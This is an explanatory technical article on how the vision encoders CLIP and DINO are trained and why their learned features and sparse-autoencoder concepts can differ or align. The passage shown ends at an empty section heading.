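# Comparing the learned concepts of vision models such as CLIP and DINO

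## What do CLIP and DINO learn from, and what is a concept inside them?

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into vectors of numbers, which other programs use to classify the image, search for similar ones, outline the objects in it or describe it in words. CLIP and DINO are two widely used families of vision encoders. In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, trained on images paired with captions, and Facebook AI Research released DINO, trained on images alone. Simple classifiers work well using the vectors from either, so both sets of vectors must contain information about dogs, wheels and faces. It is much less clear whether they contain the same information. This is hard to check because the individual numbers in a CLIP vector do not correspond to those in a DINO vector.

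One practical reason to compare encoders is that someone who has worked out what one encoder's internal features mean would like to reuse that work on the next. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) argue in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* that managing the risks of deployed models becomes impractical if analysts must study every network separately.

### What an encoder outputs

Most current encoders in both families are Vision Transformers. A Vision Transformer cuts the image into a grid of square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and a linear layer turns each patch into a vector called a patch token. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 patch tokens. The network adds one more token, which belongs to no part of the image and collects information from all of it. This is usually called the class token, though "summary token" describes it better. Each layer then updates all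 197 tokens, and each token's update can use information from the others. In a mid-sized model, each token has 768 entries.

CLIP and DINO models differ in their last step. CLIP multiplies the summary token by a learned matrix to get the final embedding, a single vector for the whole image in a space shared with captions. DINO adds a small network, the projection head, for training, but users work with the vectors from before the head. An "activation" can be the vector for one patch or the summary token, at any layer. Patch activations show where a pattern is in the image, while a summary activation shows only that it is present, so any comparison of two encoders has to specify which kind it uses.

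### How CLIP learns from captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. They first trained a network to predict each caption word by word, but it learned to recognise ImageNet's object classes three times more slowly than a simpler baseline that predicted only which words occur in the caption. They then trained CLIP to match images with their captions, which was four times more efficient than the baseline.

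Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs ($N$ was 32,768). The image encoder produces a vector for each image and a separate text encoder produces one for each caption. Training compares them by cosine similarity, which for two vectors $u$ and $v$ is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite; their lengths play no part. If $x_i$ is the embedding of image $i$ and $y_j$ that of caption $j$, both scaled to length 1, the similarity is just $x_i\cdot y_j$. The batch gives an $N\times N$ table of these numbers, with the true pairs on the diagonal. The contrastive loss is

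$$L_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}} + \log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right).$$

The first term measures how well the model picks out the caption that belongs to image $i$ from the $N$ captions. The second measures how well it picks out the image that belongs to caption $i$ from the $N$ images. Lowering the loss pulls true pairs together and pushes the other $N^2-N$ combinations apart. Cosines range only from −1 to 1, which is too narrow for confident answers, so the factor $t$ scales them up. The network learns $t$ along with its other parameters, starting at about 14, with a cap at 100.

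*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduced SigLIP, a Google variant of CLIP that replaces the multiple-choice question with a separate yes-or-no decision on every image-caption pair. The loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma\big(z_{ij}(t\,x_i\cdot y_j + b)\big)$, where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$, $z_{ij}$ is 1 if the image and caption match and −1 otherwise, and $b$ is a learned offset that starts at −10 because nearly all pairs are mismatched.

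A visual detail reduces either loss only to the extent that it helps the model tell one caption from another. This is the main complaint of researchers who train on images alone. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet et al., 2023) points out that captions only approximate what an image contains, and that a model trained on them may never learn pixel-level detail.

### How DINO learns without captions

DINO must generate its own training signal. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that uses two networks with the same architecture, a student and a teacher. The method cuts each image into two large "global" crops, which typically cover more than half of it, and several small "local" ones, and randomly alters their colours and sharpness. The student receives all the crops, while the teacher receives only the global ones.

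Each network's head ends in $K$ numbers, which a softmax turns into a probability distribution. The $K$ outputs work like classes, except that nobody has said what the classes are. Training then adjusts the student so that its distribution for one crop agrees with the teacher's distribution for a different crop of the same image:

$$L_{\text{DINO}} = \sum_{x\,\in\,\text{global}}\;\sum_{x'\neq x} H\big(P_t(x),P_s(x')\big),\qquad H(p,q)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\log q_k .$$

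Here $P_t$ and $P_s$ are the teacher's and student's distributions, and $x'$ runs over all crops. A small crop of a dog's ear must produce the same output as a large crop of the whole dog, so the student can succeed only by connecting parts to wholes.

The teacher's weights are a slow moving average of the student's, $\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_s$, with $\lambda$ rising from 0.996 to 1, so the teacher is not trained separately. Caron and colleagues found that the teacher performs better than the student throughout training, which is why the student benefits from copying it.

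The two networks could agree perfectly without learning anything if they gave the same output for every image. CLIP avoids this collapse because its training pushes the embeddings of mismatched images and captions apart. DINO has no mismatched pairs, so it prevents collapse by adjusting the teacher's output in two ways. Centring subtracts a running average from the $K$ numbers, which stops any one of them from dominating but, on its own, pushes the output towards a uniform distribution. Sharpening, which uses a low softmax temperature, has the opposite effect and balances the centring.

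The original loss acts on the summary token, so it shapes patch tokens only indirectly. DINOv2 adds a second objective, taken from a method named iBOT, that acts on them directly. The procedure hides some patches from the student but not from the teacher, and the student must reproduce the teacher's output at the hidden places:

$$L_{\text{iBOT}} = -\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{masked}} p_{t,i}\cdot\log p_{s,i}.$$

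Oquab and colleagues also moved from the ImageNet collection to 142 million images, which they selected automatically from the web.

### The current versions

As of October 2026, the newest models in the DINO and CLIP families appear to be DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a 6.7-billion-parameter model on a mixture built around 1.7 billion curated images. After roughly 200,000 training steps, the model kept improving at classifying whole images but got worse at outlining objects, because the patch tokens became less local. To fix this, they used Gram anchoring, which pushes the cosine similarities between all the patches of an image towards those from an earlier checkpoint. The patch vectors can still change, as long as their similarities to one another stay about the same.

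SigLIP 2 is harder to contrast with DINO because its training borrows from DINO's. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sigmoid loss, adds a captioning task, and for the last 20% of training also adds DINO-style self-distillation and masked prediction. Other recent encoders combine the two kinds of training from the start, as *TIPSv2* (2026) does, or train one student to imitate several finished models. *C-RADIOv4* (Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues, 2026) uses SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 as two of its three teachers. Comparing DINOv3 with SigLIP 2 would therefore isolate the effect of captions less well than comparing DINOv2 with the original CLIP. The work on shared concepts mostly uses the older models. Thasarathan and colleagues, for instance, compare DINOv2, the first SigLIP and a classifier trained on ImageNet labels, and their results may not hold for the newer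 versions.

### A concept is a direction

An activation $a$ with $d$ entries is a point in a $d$-dimensional space. A concept here is a visual pattern that the model represents in a recoverable way, usually as a direction in that space, meaning a vector $v$ such that $a\cdot v$ is large when the pattern is present in the image and small when it is absent. The pattern can be simple, like a colour or a texture, or complex, like a crowd of faces. Treating concepts as directions is a working assumption, but a reasonable one, since simple linear classifiers can extract a lot of information from the late layers of CLIP and DINO.

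Individual neurons, which are the coordinate axes, are poor units for studying concepts because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The standard explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept direction cannot have its own axis.

For example, a model with two neurons could represent three concepts, with stripes along $(1,0)$, grass along $(0,1)$ and a dog's face along $(0.6,0.8)$. The first neuron responds to stripes and, less strongly, to dogs' faces. The second responds to grass and to dogs' faces. Neither neuron represents only one concept, but the dog's face still has a definite direction.

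### Finding the directions with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for such directions without being told what they are. It rests on the assumption that although a model may represent thousands of concepts, any one image contains only a few of them. In the TopK version that Thasarathan and colleagues use, an activation $a$ goes through two steps:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a-b_{\text{pre}})\big),\qquad \hat a = zD = \sum_{k=1}^{m} z_k d_k .$$

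The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ and multiplies by a learned matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, which gives $m$ numbers, one per latent. The TopK rule keeps the $K$ largest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder adds up the vectors $d_k$ of the latents that were kept, each weighted by its value. These vectors are the rows of the dictionary $D$, and each is a candidate concept. Usually $m$ is several times larger than $d$, which makes the dictionary overcomplete and lets it represent concepts in superposition.

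Training collects activations from many images as the rows of a matrix $A$, does the same with the codes $Z$, and minimises the reconstruction error

$$L_{\text{SAE}} = \|A - ZD\|_F,$$

the square root of the sum of all squared differences. Older SAEs add a penalty on large codes to keep them sparse; TopK simply fixes the number of active latents.

In the toy model, the three concept directions serve as both the dictionary and the encoder weights, the offset is zero, and $K=1$. An example image gives the activation $a=(2,4)$.

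- The encoder computes $2$ for stripes, $4$ for grass and $0.6\times2+0.8\times4=4.4$ for the dog's face.
- TopK keeps only the largest, so $z=(0,0,4.4)$.
- The decoder returns $\hat a = 4.4\times(0.6,0.8)=(2.64,\,3.52)$.
- The error is $(-0.64,\,0.48)$, which has length $0.8$. Grass alone would have given $(0,4)$, an error of length $2$.

With $K=2$, these weights would give a worse reconstruction. Grass and dog's face would both stay active, and because their directions overlap, the decoder would count the shared part twice and return $(2.64,\,7.52)$. Real SAEs learn the encoder and the dictionary together, so they can correct for this overlap.

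To judge a reconstruction over many images, researchers often use the share of variance that it explains:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i\|a_i-\hat a_i\|^2}{\sum_i\|a_i-\bar a\|^2},$$

where $\bar a$ is the mean activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, predicting the mean every time scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative. Add a second image to the toy data with activation $(4,0)$, which the stripes latent reconstructs exactly. The mean is $(3,2)$, the total squared distance from it is $10$, the remaining squared error is $0.64$, and $R^2=0.936$. Unlike cosine similarity, $R^2$ also counts an error of length: a reconstruction that points the right way but is far too short scores badly.

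The loss has no term for meaning. People name a latent after training by looking at the images that activate it most, and whether the names fit has to be tested. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, using the tree of word meanings that ImageNet's classes belong to, in which a corgi is a kind of dog. For each unit, they took the classes that activate it, found the smallest category in the tree containing them all, and computed how much of that category the unit covers. None of DINOv2's 61,440 original units covered more than 99% of its category, compared with 479 of 491,520 SAE latents and 6 of 491,520 random directions.

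The SAEs had eight times as many candidates as the original model, so the fair comparison is with random directions, and the SAEs clearly do better. Still, 479 is about one latent in a thousand. The measure is also crude, because a latent that fires on a single class gets a perfect score, while one that detects stripes wherever they occur gets none. In another test, a linear classifier on the SAE codes did slightly better than one on the raw DINOv2 activations for ordinary ImageNet photographs (83.8% against 83.2%), but much worse for paintings, cartoons and other artistic renditions (66.3% against 75.2%). This suggests that the codes leave out some information in the activations. The group trained its SAEs on photographs, so a dictionary probably reflects its training images as well as the model.

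### Two dictionaries, no common numbering

Suppose someone trains one SAE on DINO and another on CLIP, each with 8,192 latents. Latent 500 might respond to bicycle spokes in the DINO SAE and to birthday parties in the CLIP SAE, because the numbering is arbitrary. Reordering an SAE's latents, in the encoder and dictionary together, changes neither its reconstructions nor its loss, so training does not favor any particular order. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) describes the result as isolated concept spaces, one for each model. Taking the cosine similarity between a DINO concept vector and a CLIP concept vector does not show whether they match either. The vectors may have different numbers of entries, and even when the numbers are equal, the third entry of one has no particular relation to the third entry of the other.

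## Why do features differ even between models that hold the same information?

Some differences between CLIP's and DINO's features don't reflect differences in what the models have learned. Training leaves a model's coordinates partly arbitrary, so two models can hold the same information along different axes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can also split the same activations into concepts in more than one way, so two SAEs trained on the same model can produce different concepts. A comparison of what the models have learned has to account for both effects.

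### Rotating CLIP's embeddings leaves the loss unchanged

CLIP's loss depends on the embeddings only through the dot products between images and captions. A rotation moves vectors but keeps their lengths and the angles between them, so it keeps their dot products too. In symbols, a rotation matrix $R$ satisfies $R^\top R=I$, and therefore

$$(Rx)\cdot(Ry)=x^\top R^\top R\,y=x\cdot y .$$

For example, if two-dimensional vectors represent one image and two captions, rotating all three vectors 90 degrees anticlockwise sends each $(a,b)$ to $(-b,a)$.

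| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | $(0.6,\,0.8)$ | $(-0.8,\,0.6)$ |
| Caption about a dog | $(0.8,\,0.6)$ | $(-0.6,\,0.8)$ |
| Caption about a cake | $(0.8,\,-0.6)$ | $(0.6,\,0.8)$ |

Before the turn, the photograph's dot product is $0.48+0.48=0.96$ with the dog caption and $0.48-0.48=0$ with the cake caption. The turn changes neither value, so any loss computed from them stays the same. But the dot product between the photograph's old and new vectors is $-0.48+0.48=0$, so someone who compared the two models entry by entry would conclude that they represent the photograph in unrelated ways.

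*Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (Gupta, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about contrastive models in general. CLIP can easily reach the rotated solution because both of its encoders end in a learned matrix, and multiplying those two matrices by $R$ gives the rotated model without changing any other weight. The loss is the same for both versions, so the random starting weights help determine which one training produces. SigLIP's loss also uses only dot products, so rotation leaves it unchanged too.

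CLIP scales every embedding to length 1, which rules out stretching. Multiplying the image embeddings by any invertible matrix $A$ and the caption embeddings by $(A^{-1})^\top$ would preserve the dot products, but it would generally change the embeddings' lengths. An image embedding $x$ keeps length 1 only if $x^\top(A^\top A-I)\,x=0$. In $d$ dimensions, the symmetric matrix $A^\top A-I$ has $d(d+1)/2$ independent entries, so that many sufficiently varied images force it to be zero, and $A$ must then be a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. This takes three images in two dimensions and 131,328 in 512 dimensions, far fewer than CLIP's training set contains.

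### How much of the difference between two CLIP models is rotation?

Separately trained models also differ in their data and architecture, so a rotation need not account for everything. Gupta and colleagues measured how far it goes. They paired OpenAI's CLIP with a CLIP model trained on the public LAION-400M collection, with SigLIP, and with FLAVA, another model trained on images and text. For each pair, they ran both image encoders on the same photographs of cats and dogs, subtracted each model's mean embedding, and looked for the rotation or reflection that brings the two sets closest together:

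$$\hat Q=\arg\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\|\tilde X-QX\|_F ,$$

where the columns of $X$ and $\tilde X$ are the two models' embeddings of the same images. This problem has an exact solution. Before alignment, the two models' embeddings of the same image had a cosine similarity near 0. Afterwards it was about 0.8 to 0.9.

Part of that rise may come from adding the target model's mean back before measuring, as Gupta and colleagues did. A model's image embeddings all lie in one region of the space, so a shared mean raises every cosine. Their other tests are more convincing. The same matrix $\hat Q$, fitted only on images, also aligned the two models' captions. Fitting it on photographs from 10 to 15 breeds was enough for it to work on other breeds. Matching images and captions to the right class also worked about as well without adding the mean back. When they allowed any linear map, or a small neural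 network, the fit improved on images but got worse on captions, which suggests that the extra freedom mostly served to fit peculiarities of the images.

It may seem odd that models trained on different collections agree this well. Gupta and colleagues start their explanation from the score that minimises the contrastive loss when data is unlimited:

$$s^*(x,y)=\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}+C .$$

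The fraction is how often an image and a caption occur together, divided by how often they would by chance. If a caption goes with 1% of all images but with 20% of images like $x$, the fraction is 20 and its logarithm is about 3. Dropping blurry photographs from the collection doesn't change the fraction, as long as blur is equally common under every caption. Two models trained on differently filtered collections can therefore learn the same scores, and so the same geometry up to a rotation.

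The assumption about blur is strong, though. A collection with extra photographs of dogs violates it, because the caption then predicts which images the collector kept. The explanation also applies only to models that match images with captions. DINO is trained without captions, so $s^*$ is not defined for it.

### DINO's head can undo changes to the backbone

The output $h$ of DINO's backbone, the part before the projection head, reaches the loss only through the head. Caron and colleagues built the head from a three-layer network, a step that scales the result to length 1, and a final linear layer with $K$ outputs. *DINO as a von Mises-Fisher mixture model* (Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this last layer. It receives a vector $y$ with 256 entries, and output $k$ is the dot product of $y$ with a learned vector $w_k$, called a prototype. Rotating $y$ and all the prototypes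 together therefore changes none of the outputs, just as in CLIP.

But users work with $h$, for which the loss allows even more freedom. The head's first layer multiplies $h$ by a matrix $W_1$. Suppose the backbone produced $Mh$ instead of $h$, for some invertible matrix $M$. The head could cancel the change by replacing $W_1$ with $W_1M^{-1}$:

$$(W_1M^{-1})(Mh)=W_1h .$$

Everything after this layer stays the same, including the loss. $M$ can stretch $h$ as well as rotate it, because $h$ doesn't need to have length 1.

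DINO's loss does not determine how similar two images' backbone outputs are, because the head's weights can compensate when an entry of those outputs is rescaled. For example, if two images have backbone outputs $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$, a neuron in the head with weights $(2,4)$ computes $10$ for the first image and $14$ for the second. Multiplying the first entry of every backbone output by ten gives $(30,1)$ and $(10,3)$, and dividing the neuron's first weight by ten gives $(0.2,4)$. The neuron still computes $10$ and $14$, but the cosine similarity between the two backbone outputs rises from 0.6 to 0.97.

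Training probably rules out most extreme stretches but still allows rotations. Caron and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step and so favours solutions with small weights. A large stretch usually requires large weights somewhere in the network, whereas a rotation leaves the overall size of $W_1$ unchanged. This is only a tendency of the training procedure, and the loss alone does not guarantee it.

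### When theory guarantees a linear map

So far the argument shows that two equally good models can differ by a linear map. It doesn't show that they can differ only by a linear map, which would be more useful to someone who wants to translate between them. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a result of this kind. It applies to models that choose an answer $y$ from a set $S$ with probability

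$$p(y\mid x,S)=\frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'\in S}e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}} ,$$

where $f$ and $g$ are flexible networks whose outputs have $M$ entries. The part of CLIP's loss that picks a caption for an image has this form, with the batch's captions as $S$ and the factor $t$ absorbed into $f$.

Suppose a second model, with networks $f'$ and $g'$, gives exactly the same probabilities. Take any two answers, $y_A$ and $y_B$, and divide the probability of one by that of the other. The sum in the denominator cancels, and taking logarithms gives

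$$\big(g'(y_A)-g'(y_B)\big)\cdot f'(x)=\big(g(y_A)-g(y_B)\big)\cdot f(x).$$

This is a linear equation for $f'(x)$, and its coefficients are the same for every image. With $M$ such pairs of answers, one can put the differences on the left into the columns of a matrix $L'$ and those on the right into $L$, so that $L'^\top f'(x)=L^\top f(x)$. If both matrices are invertible, then

$$f'(x)=(L'^\top)^{-1}L^\top f(x)=A\,f(x).$$

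The same matrix $A$ works for every image. $L$ and $L'$ must be invertible, which requires answers varied enough that their differences span all $M$ dimensions. This is called the diversity condition, and a classifier needs at least $M+1$ classes to meet it. CLIP should meet it easily, because each batch contains far more captions than an embedding has entries.

The theorem is about perfect models, so Roeder and colleagues also tested imperfect ones. They trained pairs of networks on small photographs to identify which lower patch belongs with a given upper patch. The two networks' outputs became closer to linear transformations of each other with more training, more data or more neurons. In four sizes of the language model GPT-2, the last layer, which the theorem covers, was more similar between models than three earlier layers were.

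### Why the guarantee does not reach from CLIP to DINO

The proof needs the two models' probabilities to be equal. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) showed that almost equal probabilities are not enough for its conclusion to hold, even for two models of the same kind. Suppose one classifier gives a cat picture probabilities of 0.9989 for "cat", 0.001 for "dog" and 0.0001 for "truck", and a second classifier swaps the last two values. Both have the same loss on this picture. But the logarithm of the ratio of dog to truck is $+2.3$ for the first classifier and $-2.3$ for the second, and the proof builds its matrices from such ratios.

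Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models that can make nearly the same predictions from very different embeddings. As they lengthened the vectors that represent the classes, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the models' predicted probabilities differ, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the embeddings, which is 1 if a linear map connects them, never rose above 0.001.

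A milder version also appeared in ordinary training. Two classifiers had nearly the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but one placed trucks between cars and ships, while the other placed them between cars and horses. Their mean correlation was only 0.55. These classifiers had embeddings with just two entries, which leaves little room for ten classes, so larger models may learn more similar representations. In a separate test on artificial data, wider networks did.

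The theorem doesn't apply to CLIP and DINO because it requires two models to give equal probabilities to the same set of answers, and these models share no such set. CLIP assigns probabilities to captions, while DINO assigns them to $K$ outputs that have no fixed meaning. The theorem also concerns only the vector that enters the final dot product. For DINO, that would be $y$ inside the discarded head. For CLIP, it is the final embedding, which excludes the patch activations that many comparisons use.

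Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, go some way towards removing the last restriction. They prove that earlier layers, which reach the output through a nonlinear network, should also agree between training runs, up to a rotation, reflection or shift and an error of at most

$$\varepsilon=c\,\Delta\sqrt{2L+L^2}.$$

Here $c$ and $\Delta$ are constants that do not depend on the model, and $1+L$ limits how much the network's remaining layers stretch or shrink small distances. If those layers preserve small distances exactly, $L$ and the error are both zero. The bound loosens quickly, though, since a distortion of 10% already makes the square root 0.46. Nelson and colleagues note that the distortion is hard to measure in real networks. Their theorem still compares training runs of one model whose outputs agree, so it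 does not cover CLIP and DINO either. There may be a linear map between the two, but finding out requires experiments.

### Some axes are less arbitrary than others

Even when rotating the features leaves the loss unchanged, other parts of the training procedure can favour certain axes. Many networks apply a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to each neuron separately. ReLU turns $(1,-1)$ into $(1,0)$. Rotating the vector by 90 degrees first gives $(1,1)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1,-1)$. The results differ, so the neurons of such a layer are not interchangeable with rotated axes. However, swapping two neurons along with all their connections does not change what the network computes.

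The optimiser can have a similar effect. Caron and colleagues trained DINO with AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Rotating the axes mixes the weights, so AdamW would take a different path in rotated coordinates.

Researchers call axes that training favours in this way privileged axes, and there is some evidence that different networks share them. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) cites 2024 work by Khosla and colleagues, in which single units in neural networks and in brains responded in systematically similar ways. That would be very unlikely if every network's axes were random. *Contravariance Theory* attributes the similarity to the task, on the grounds that a hard enough task constrains even a network's single units. If that is right, CLIP and DINO might share some axes too, but the argument gives no firm reason to expect it because they train on different tasks.

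Measurements by Nelson and colleagues suggest that privileged axes account for only part of the structure. They took two ResNet-18 image classifiers trained on the same data and mapped the activations of one onto those of the other. The average remaining error, as a fraction of the diameter of the activation space, was 0.382 with the best reordering of the neurons, 0.206 with the best rotation, and 0.175 with the best linear map. If the two networks had used the same axes, reordering would have done as well as rotating. A rotation has many more adjustable numbers, so it would fit somewhat better anyway, but the gap here is large.

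Nelson and colleagues also applied independent component analysis to each network separately, rotating its activations until the coordinates were as statistically independent as possible. This reduced the error to 0.312, closing about 40% of the gap between the best reordering and the best rotation. So the activations seem to have some preferred directions that recur between training runs, even where individual neurons do not line up with them. A sparse autoencoder is also a method for finding directions of this kind.

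### Two SAEs can disagree about the same activations

A rotation on its own is no obstacle to an SAE. If every activation $a$ becomes $Ra$, the encoder weights can become $W_{\text{enc}}R^\top$ and the offset $Rb_{\text{pre}}$, and then

$$W_{\text{enc}}R^\top(Ra-Rb_{\text{pre}})=W_{\text{enc}}(a-b_{\text{pre}}).$$

Rotating a model's activations, along with the SAE's encoder and dictionary vectors, leaves the latent values and the length of the reconstruction error unchanged. So if two models differed only by a rotation, two SAEs could find the same concepts in both, with each latent taking the same values on the same images, although the dictionary vectors would differ. Stretching the activations along one direction makes errors in that direction count for more in the loss, so a different dictionary may become the best one.

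SAEs learn different features even from identical activations, because different dictionaries can achieve the same loss. Suppose an SAE with two latents and $K=2$ must reconstruct two images with activations $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, where the first axis stands for "red" and the second for "round". One solution has the dictionary vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so one latent means "red" and the other "round". Another has unit vectors along $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, so one latent means "very red and slightly round" and the other "slightly red and very round". Both reconstruct the two images perfectly. Training may end at either one, depending on the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

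Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, measured how often such differences arise in a real encoder. They trained five SAEs on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings, changing only the seed. Each had 4,096 latents and used BatchTopK, a version of TopK that shares out the active latents across a whole batch, so that some inputs can have more than others. To compare two dictionaries, they paired each vector in one with a vector in the other so that the average similarity is as high as possible:

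$$\text{Stability}(D,D')=\max_{\pi}\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}d_k\cdot d'_{\pi(k)} ,$$

where $\pi$ runs over all the ways of pairing the $m$ vectors one to one. For vectors of length 1, this is the average cosine similarity of the best pairing. It ignores the numbering of the latents, and since both SAEs describe the same model, the coordinates are the same too. Any remaining difference comes from the dictionaries.

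The average stability was only 0.16. But when Papadimitriou and colleagues ranked the latents by energy (their average activation over the dataset), they found that the top 512 accounted for about 99% of the total energy. When they compared only the top 512 from each run, stability rose to 0.92.

These two figures imply that the rest of the dictionary hardly matches at all. If the top 512 vectors average 0.92, the other 3,584 can average only about 0.05, which is close to what unrelated directions would give. High cosines are much less likely to occur by chance in hundreds of dimensions than in two, so 0.92 is good evidence that the frequent concepts recur, but it does not show that they have exactly the same meaning in every run. In the two-dimensional example of red and round, the two dictionaries have a stability of 0.89 although a person would name their latents differently.

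Many of the rare latents still make sense to a person looking at the images that activate them. Papadimitriou and colleagues give yaks and Valentine's Day hearts as examples, whereas typical high-energy latents respond to "red" or "two women". A yak latent improves the reconstruction of very few images, so including one in the SAE barely changes the loss. Because the number of latents is limited, one training run may learn a yak latent while another learns an equally rare concept instead.

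The choice of training data has a similar effect. As the ratio of images to captions varied from 5:1 to 1:5, the SAEs learned more latents for whichever type was more common, while the high-energy latents stayed in much the same arrangement. The evidence that this arrangement is stable is weaker here than for the seeds, because it comes from comparing two-dimensional plots by eye.

The problem also occurs in language models, as Paulo and Belrose (2025) observed in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*.

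### Tying the dictionary to the data

One way to make dictionaries more stable is to give training fewer solutions to choose from. In *Archetypal SAE* (2025), Fel and colleagues did this for vision models by requiring each dictionary vector to be a weighted average of real activations:

$$d_k=\sum_i w_{ki}\,a_i,\qquad w_{ki}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_i w_{ki}=1 .$$

The dictionary vectors must lie inside the region the data spans. A relaxed version lets them lie slightly outside it, which makes accurate reconstruction easier. Fel and colleagues reported that dictionaries trained this way are much more consistent between runs.

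In the example of red and round, the constraint allows only weighted averages of $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, which are the points on the line segment between them. Neither $(1,0)$ nor $(0,1)$ lies on that segment, so the constraint excludes the first dictionary. Because codes cannot be negative, vectors on the segment can reconstruct both of its ends only if they include those ends. The only dictionary with zero error is therefore $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, and every successful training run must find it.

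But this dictionary has no separate latents for red and round, which may be the concepts the model uses. The constraint determines which dictionary training finds by favouring directions that resemble whole examples in the data. A stable dictionary is easier to compare with others, but it isn't necessarily correct.

### How large a mismatch should one expect?

Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on DINO and one on CLIP, and finds a CLIP counterpart for only 20% of the DINO latents. The mismatch could come from the models or from the SAEs. To tell which, the researcher needs to train a second SAE on the same DINO activations with a different seed. If only 25% of the first SAE's latents have a counterpart in the second, most of the mismatch with CLIP may come from the SAEs. If 90% do, the low figure for CLIP points to a difference between the models. The same check on CLIP would show whether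 its SAE is less stable than DINO's.

The comparison between CLIP and DINO has to use the same measure as the comparison between the two DINO SAEs. Papadimitriou and colleagues could compare dictionary vectors directly because all their SAEs described one model. CLIP and DINO have different coordinates, so the researcher would have to check whether two latents respond to the same images, and use that test in both comparisons.

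Frequent and rare latents also need separate baselines. If the SigLIP 2 result carries over to DINO, a high-energy DINO latent should reappear in nearly every SAE training run, so failing to find it in CLIP would be evidence that the models differ. Failing to find a rare latent, such as one for yaks, would be very weak evidence, since it could just as well be missing from another SAE trained on the same model.

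This baseline still counts somewhat too many mismatches as differences in content, because it leaves out the variation that comes from training the encoder itself. The two classifiers that disagreed about trucks had the same architecture and training images. A stricter test would be to train DINO twice, fit an SAE to each copy, and count a mismatch with CLIP as a difference in content only where the two copies of DINO agree.

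## What does CLIP represent that DINO does not, and the reverse?

Rotating or stretching a model's activations rearranges information without destroying it. But if CLIP gives two photographs the same vector and DINO gives them different ones, no map can recover DINO's distinction from CLIP's vectors, because a map sends equal inputs to equal outputs. Real encoders rarely lose a detail completely. More often, one model represents it strongly and the other so faintly that a map recovering it would also amplify a lot of noise.

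### What each kind of training favours

An ideal CLIP would discard every visual detail that doesn't help to tell captions apart. Write $f(x)$ for the embedding of image $x$ and $g(y)$ for that of caption $y$. Since $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$, the ideal score from Gupta and colleagues' argument becomes

$$t\,f(x)\cdot g(y)=\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}+C .$$

Take a photograph $x_1$ of a dog facing left and its mirror image $x_2$, and suppose that people caption both in the same ways. Then $p(y\mid x_1)=p(y\mid x_2)$ for every caption, and subtracting the two equations gives

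$$\big(f(x_1)-f(x_2)\big)\cdot g(y)=0\quad\text{for every } y .$$

If the caption embeddings span the whole space, only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, so $f(x_1)=f(x_2)$ and the embedding does not encode which way the dog faces. A real CLIP only approximates this, and some captions mention direction. The argument also applies only to the final embedding, so patch activations could still encode the dog's direction.

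By the same reasoning, CLIP should represent whatever people tend to write in captions, such as the names of objects and the makes of cars. It should also represent the words printed on a poster or packet, because captions often repeat them.

DINO's student learns to predict the teacher's output for one crop of an image from a different crop. This favours properties that the crops share, such as the kind of object, its material, the lighting and the style of the picture. The exact words on a shop sign are less useful, since a crop of the window below the sign doesn't show them. DINOv2's masked-patch objective also favours local detail. The student must predict the teacher's output at a hidden patch, which requires inferring from the surrounding patches which part of the object belongs there, where its edge runs and what texture fills it.

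These arguments give only rough expectations. For instance, the experiments suggest that DINO is more sensitive to colour than CLIP, even though DINO's training randomly changes the colours of the crops, which should make it ignore colour.

### The same images with and without captions

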